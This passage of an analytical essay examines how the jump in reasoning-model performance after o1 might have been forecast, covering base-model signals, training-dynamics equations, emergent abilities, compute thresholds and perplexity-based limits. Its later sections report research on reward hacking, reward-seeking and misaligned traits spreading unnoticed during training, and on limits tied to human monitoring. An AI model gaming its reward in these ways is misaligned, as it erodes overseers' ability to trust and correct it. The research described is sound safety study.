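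Progress in 2025 was faster than before, but large increases in reinforcement learning after o1 did not produce another jump as large as o1's. ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that such increases could bring the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours.

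The newest figures may also partly reflect AI speeding up its own development. METR estimates that benchmark progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably drove much of that increase, though it has no decisive evidence. Reasoning training may have contributed indirectly by making models useful for research, but the speed of progress in 2026 is a poor measure of what the method achieved in 2024.

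## What each explanation implies about predicting such jumps

Someone trying to forecast o1 in 2023 could have tried to predict when the gain would come, how large it would be, and in which subjects models would improve. Each explanation implies that the forecaster should have measured something different.

| Explanation | What to measure in 2023 | Who could have measured it | What it would have given |
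|---|---|---|---|
| Better base models | Rare successes and useful habits in many sampled answers | Laboratories, and outsiders in part | Direction and a rough date |
| Longer answers | The same training run under several length limits | Only someone already training | Size of the next gain |
| More computing power | Several runs of different lengths | Only someone already training | Size, within one method |
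| Checkable tasks | Which subjects have answer keys or automatic tests | Anyone | Direction |
| Algorithms and attention | Which faults held teams back, and who was working on them | Only the teams themselves | Very little |

### Early signs in the base model

If training strengthens correct answers that a base model already produces, a developer can look for those answers before training. A success rate of 0.1% doesn't show up in an ordinary test, but 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A thousand attempts at each of 30 competition problems, with 1,000 tokens per attempt, come to 30 million tokens. That is less than a thousandth of what R1-Zero probably generated during training, so a laboratory could easily have run this test in 2023.

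OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. That forecast concerned pretraining, and it is harder to predict what reinforcement learning will add.

Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with one recipe, which allows a rough test. For the six whose competition results appear above, ranking by MATH-500 score before training gives nearly the same order as ranking by later gain on AIME 2024 (rank correlation 0.94). Their AIME scores before training were less useful because most were close to zero. A forecaster would therefore have done better with a test of medium difficulty than with AIME itself. However, this comparison covers only six models and was made with hindsight, and Qwen's familiarity with MATH problems may inflate the correlation.

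Pass@k is the more obvious early sign, since it shows which problems a model can solve at all, but it works better as a rough ceiling than as a forecast. Yue and colleagues measured how far a trained model's pass@1 falls short of its base model's pass@256. The gap was large for all six algorithms and varied little between them. In the token-borrowing study, for example, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, while the trained model's pass@1 was 19.3%. A forecast of 61.6% would have implied more than four times the actual gain.

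The share of mixed groups shows whether training can start, but not how far it will go. Agashe and colleagues' word-sorting and grid puzzles both began at a 1.3% success rate, but ordinary training raised one to 53% and the other to only 6%.

The AI company Reflection has published a more successful attempt at prediction. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its researchers forecast the gains from 318 post-training runs using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began. They assumed that the average reward $R$ grows at the rate

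$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes how fast the training recipe learns, and the researchers estimated it from a single completed run. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling alone. In terms of variance explained, that is about 62% against 21%.

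The spread of rewards probably predicts jumps better than pass@k does because it measures how fast training moves, and many runs stop long before they reach the ceiling that pass@k estimates. The spread also reflects the share of mixed groups, since a group in which every answer earns the same reward has a spread of zero.

This is good evidence that a starting model contains usable information about the result. But the runs trained Reflection's model in skills such as following instructions, admitting ignorance and holding a conversation, not in competition mathematics, and they came from one company. Most importantly for 2023, the forecast needs the constant from a completed run, and a team that had never made the method work had no such run.

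Even with a working method, Reflection found a case in which a model's starting score did not predict how fast it would improve. Its researchers made the reasoning in their fine-tuning examples for conversation shorter and less formulaic. The fine-tuned model's conversation score stayed the same, but it then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

### How a gradual change can produce a sudden gain

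Reflection's researchers used a second equation for habits, such as backtracking or a particular style of formatting. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that show a habit, and let $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ be its log-odds. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $g$ is how much more reward answers with the habit earn than the others, in standard deviations. The factor $\pi$ appears because training can push a habit only through the rollouts that contain it. A rare habit therefore spreads very slowly at first, however useful it is.

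Suppose each generation of base models checks and retries twice as often as the previous one. Answers that check and retry solve a hard problem 60% of the time, compared with 10% for other answers. A developer applies the same training run to every generation, long enough that $2\kappa\eta g\,t = 50$, an illustrative value. Solving the equation with $g$ held constant gives the following results.

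| Generation | Answers with the habit before training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Run lengths needed for the habit to reach half of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2% | 11.0% | 19.7% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4% | 12.0% | 56.8% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 8% | 14.0% | 58.2% | 0.3 |

The base models improve by only a point or two per generation, but the gain from training rises from half a point in the third generation to 45 points in the fifth. A developer who tried the method on the first three generations would reasonably have given up.

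Researchers could have predicted the change early from the last column, which falls by about half each time and so would eventually drop below 1. Estimating it takes two measurements on the base model and one on the recipe. Among 5,000 answers from the first generation, about 12 would show the habit, and about 7 of those would be right, compared with one or two of 12 answers without it. That is enough to show that the habit is present and useful. The recipe's constant is harder to measure, but a longer run on an old model could provide it. Training the third generation for three times as long would have raised its accuracy to about 59%, which the sixth generation reached with the standard run.

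Fine-tuning on examples of the habit would also have worked. In this calculation, raising the habit's share from 1% to 4% has the same effect as waiting two generations. This is one possible explanation for Gandhi and colleagues' success with Llama.

If the developer's estimate of the constant were wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date would move by only about one generation. The calculation is much too simple to apply directly to o1, because it models a single habit, assumes that habit's advantage stays fixed, and uses an equation that Reflection tested on other kinds of behavior.

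### The dispute over emergent abilities

Before o1, researchers who argued about sudden gains mostly meant gains from pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of its examples was chain-of-thought prompting. Asking a model to write out its steps beat asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about $10^{23}$ operations or more.

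Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each of 20 digits right with probability $p$, the chance of a fully correct answer is $p^{20}$. As $p$ improves steadily, that chance stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. A score that counts the correct digits shows the steady improvement. A much larger test also shows it, because it can distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

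This reply is good advice for forecasters, and it supports sampling many attempts from a base model, but it applies less well to reinforcement learning. A checker that compares only final answers is an all-or-nothing score, and it determines what the model learns. A researcher can use a score with partial credit to see that a weak model is getting closer to the right answer, but the model still gets no reward in training for coming close. Steady progress in the base model can therefore cause a real jump in what training achieves, as well as an apparent one.

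In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed a way to predict such jumps. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more fine-tuning data it appears in weaker models still. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, then extrapolated the trend to almost no data to estimate when a model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability. On four standard tests, including GSM8K, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. The computing power used for training has recently grown about fourfold a year, so a factor of four gives about a year's warning.

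The same idea could have been used to test models for reasoning. A laboratory in 2023 could have fine-tuned its best model on a small set of long solutions, with the mistakes and corrections left in, and checked whether accuracy on hard problems rose. Later results suggest that this test would have been informative on recent models. For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning far outperformed a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning.

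That example would have been hard to reproduce in 2023, because the samples came from a model that already reasoned well and no such model was available to copy. People could have written a small set by hand, but only if they had known which kind of solution to write. A failed probe also doesn't prove much, because the examples might have been bad.

### Forecasts from a run in progress

The explanations based on length limits and computing power allow more precise forecasts, but only after training has begun to work. Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curves predicted a run's later scores from its first half. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. found a related regularity in the models' weights, where the most important part of the change develops along a straight line during training. They saw this in 13 models and with 10 algorithms.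 By extending the line from a short early stretch, they could skip much of the training and finish up to 2.5 times as fast, while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

A developer in 2023 could have plotted accuracy against training by training one setup for two or three different lengths of time. There is no public record of anyone doing this for reasoning at a useful scale. In 2025, after o3's release, Epoch AI still knew of no rigorous scaling laws for reasoning training. It relied instead on charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek, in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training. Both companies published their charts alongside the results that a forecaster would have wanted to predict, too late to forecast them.

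Once a method works, such curves are a reasonable guide to the size of the next gain. Someone who had seen o1's chart in September 2024 had reason to expect that ten times as much reinforcement learning would help again, as it did with o3. Reflection likewise reported later that Beam's scores were still rising, with no sign of a plateau, after more than 100 million rollouts, about 20 times as many as in R1-Zero's run.

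These curves don't account for changes to the method. R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit at step 8,200, and no curve fitted to the earlier steps would have predicted that jump. A forecaster could have anticipated it by counting how many answers the old limit cut off, especially on the hardest problems. That count is easy to collect, but only the developer has it.

A curve also cannot predict when a first success will occur. In the example with six generations, a run on the third generation would have produced a nearly flat line, and extrapolating from it would have led to the wrong conclusion about the fifth.

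### Subjects, faults and attention

Anyone could have predicted in 2023 that mathematics and programming would improve first, because they have answer keys and automatic tests. The prediction would have been largely right, since o1 gained most on those subjects and human raters saw no improvement on some writing tasks. But the same reasoning would have been just as valid in 2021, so it can't be used to predict when the jump would happen. It is also of little use for predicting gains in subjects in between, such as the science questions on which o1 improved by 27 points.

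This forecast becomes less reliable over time because developers can extend the list of subjects by building better judges. Reflection used a learned reward based on human preferences to train Beam to hold better conversations. With the first version of the recipe, the model's scores peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited the reward. The scores levelled off with the second version and rose throughout training with the third. The company had improved the recipe with stronger judges, harder comparisons and fixes for the exploits it found. A forecaster who in 2024 ruled out progress wherever no program can check the answer would have been too pessimistic, although the exception is modest because the gains were on the company's own conversation test.

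If the delay came mainly from faulty settings and researchers' choice of projects, outsiders had almost nothing to measure. Predicting the date would have meant predicting when a particular team would find a bug or decide to give a simple idea a longer trial. Even OpenAI's researchers could not have predicted that reliably. Large purchases of processors sometimes reveal a company's plans, but R1-Zero's final run was too short and cheap to stand out from a laboratory's other work.

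Such forecasts became much easier once o1 was public. OpenAI had shown that the method worked and that more training improved the results, and other companies had strong base models or were about to finish them. A forecaster could predict that someone would match o1 within a year without a theory about which ingredient had been missing.

### Which traits spread during training

Some researchers now try to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model's behavior, not just its scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation relates the spread of a trait to the covariance between having the trait and the number of offspring. In the version for training, an answer's advantage replaces the number of offspring.

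Suppose a quarter of a model's rollouts are correct, and that 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones use bullet points. Under DeepSeek's scoring rule, correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. The average advantage is zero, so the covariance is

$$0.25 \times 0.30 \times 1.73 + 0.75 \times 0.10 \times (-0.58) \approx +0.09$$

It is positive, so bullet points become more common although nobody rewarded them. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely matched what happened in language models trained with GRPO. They warn that the process can amplify undesirable traits without anyone noticing.

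If no rollout uses bullet points, the covariance is zero and selection can't favor them. Reflection faced this problem when it wanted Beam to decline questions it could not answer. Because the starting model rarely did this, the company first fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were refusals to guess. The argument about checking and backtracking relies on the same logic. But a trait can still appear when the covariance is zero, because all of a model's behavior depends on the same weights, and an update meant to change one habit can also change another.

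Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training setups. They aim to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause instead of correcting the behavior afterwards. They also hope that measurements will give the field a shared way to compare and test the verbal arguments that now dominate it.

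The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting share multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

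The essay's evidence comes only from a toy model. If the result holds for real models, it would allow a warning before the trait becomes common. It would also be uncomfortable, because developers use varied tasks to make reasoning carry over to new subjects.

Reflection's equation for habits has had a more practical test. Using only measurements from the starting model and the constant from the earlier run, it predicted whether a misbehavior would spread or shrink under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to choose filters and reward changes that suppressed formulaic structure and unnecessary formatting. Graders can easily detect these mild faults, but a misbehavior they overlook would also be missing from the measurements.

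### Safety tests and limits on computing power

A test measures only what a model can do with the training it has had so far. OpenAI apparently built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, so anyone who had concluded from GPT-4o's AIME results that the base model was weak at mathematics would have been shown to be wrong within four months.

The same can happen with undesirable behavior. Reflection cites recent industry reports that most safety-relevant behavior is already present after the initial fine-tuning. Its own measurements also showed that this stage is informative, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behavior is. A safety test before reinforcement learning is therefore useful for deciding what to watch, but it is a poor substitute for a test afterwards.

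When a model's weights are public, its developer cannot control how others train it further. DeepSeek released V3 less than a month before R1, and any well-equipped laboratory could have attempted the training that produced R1. A more cautious test would include a serious attempt to improve the model first, by fine-tuning it on good examples and giving it room for long answers. Snell and colleagues' results suggest that this can reveal some abilities about a year early. It would still miss abilities that depend on methods nobody has invented yet.

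Rules based on computing power can also miss such jumps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about $3 \times 10^{24}$, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably added less than one percent to that. The total therefore barely changed as one of the better ordinary models became one that rivalled o1. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved GPT-4o about as much as nine times the pretraining would have. If so, a threshold based on older models would have to be roughly ten times lower to cover equally capable reasoning models.

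A separate threshold for reinforcement learning would not solve the problem. Epoch AI points out that fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can provide much of a model's reasoning ability, as with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, so it is unclear what should count as reasoning training. Thresholds on total computing power have become somewhat more informative since 2024, because developers now use a larger share of that power for reinforcement learning, but they still don't capture gains from better data and methods.

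### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models. He regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction should show where AI is heading.

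overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes the figures OpenAI released. They are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, their "closest approximation of model IQ", as the shared measure. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still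 monitor what models do. They did not say where it should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

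The history of o1 supports Kaplan's main objection. In his figures, o1 has almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a much higher score on the capability index. A limit of 0.89 on that loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Pachocki could reasonably reply that if post-training mostly brings out what a base model already contains, GPT-4o had o1's potential all along and perplexity measured it correctly. A limit on perplexity would then cap what later training could achieve. But regulators would have to set that limit according to the best post-training anyone might apply, which nobody knew in May 2024. A limit based on what GPT-4o could visibly do would have been too loose by 15 points within months, and by 22 points once o3 arrived.

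The figures also complicate the base-model explanation of the timing. If OpenAI's and Kaplan's numbers use the same scale, as they appear to, loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by less than 0.02 from GPT-4 to the model behind o1, even allowing for rounding. By this measure, OpenAI had a base model nearly as good as o1's in March 2023. But average loss on general text is a coarse measure. A developer could add a lot of mathematics and worked reasoning to the training data without changing the loss much, and OctoThinker showed that such data can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. To forecast the next such gain, a developer would have to measure skill in mathematics and reasoning directly, on problems the model still almost always gets wrong.
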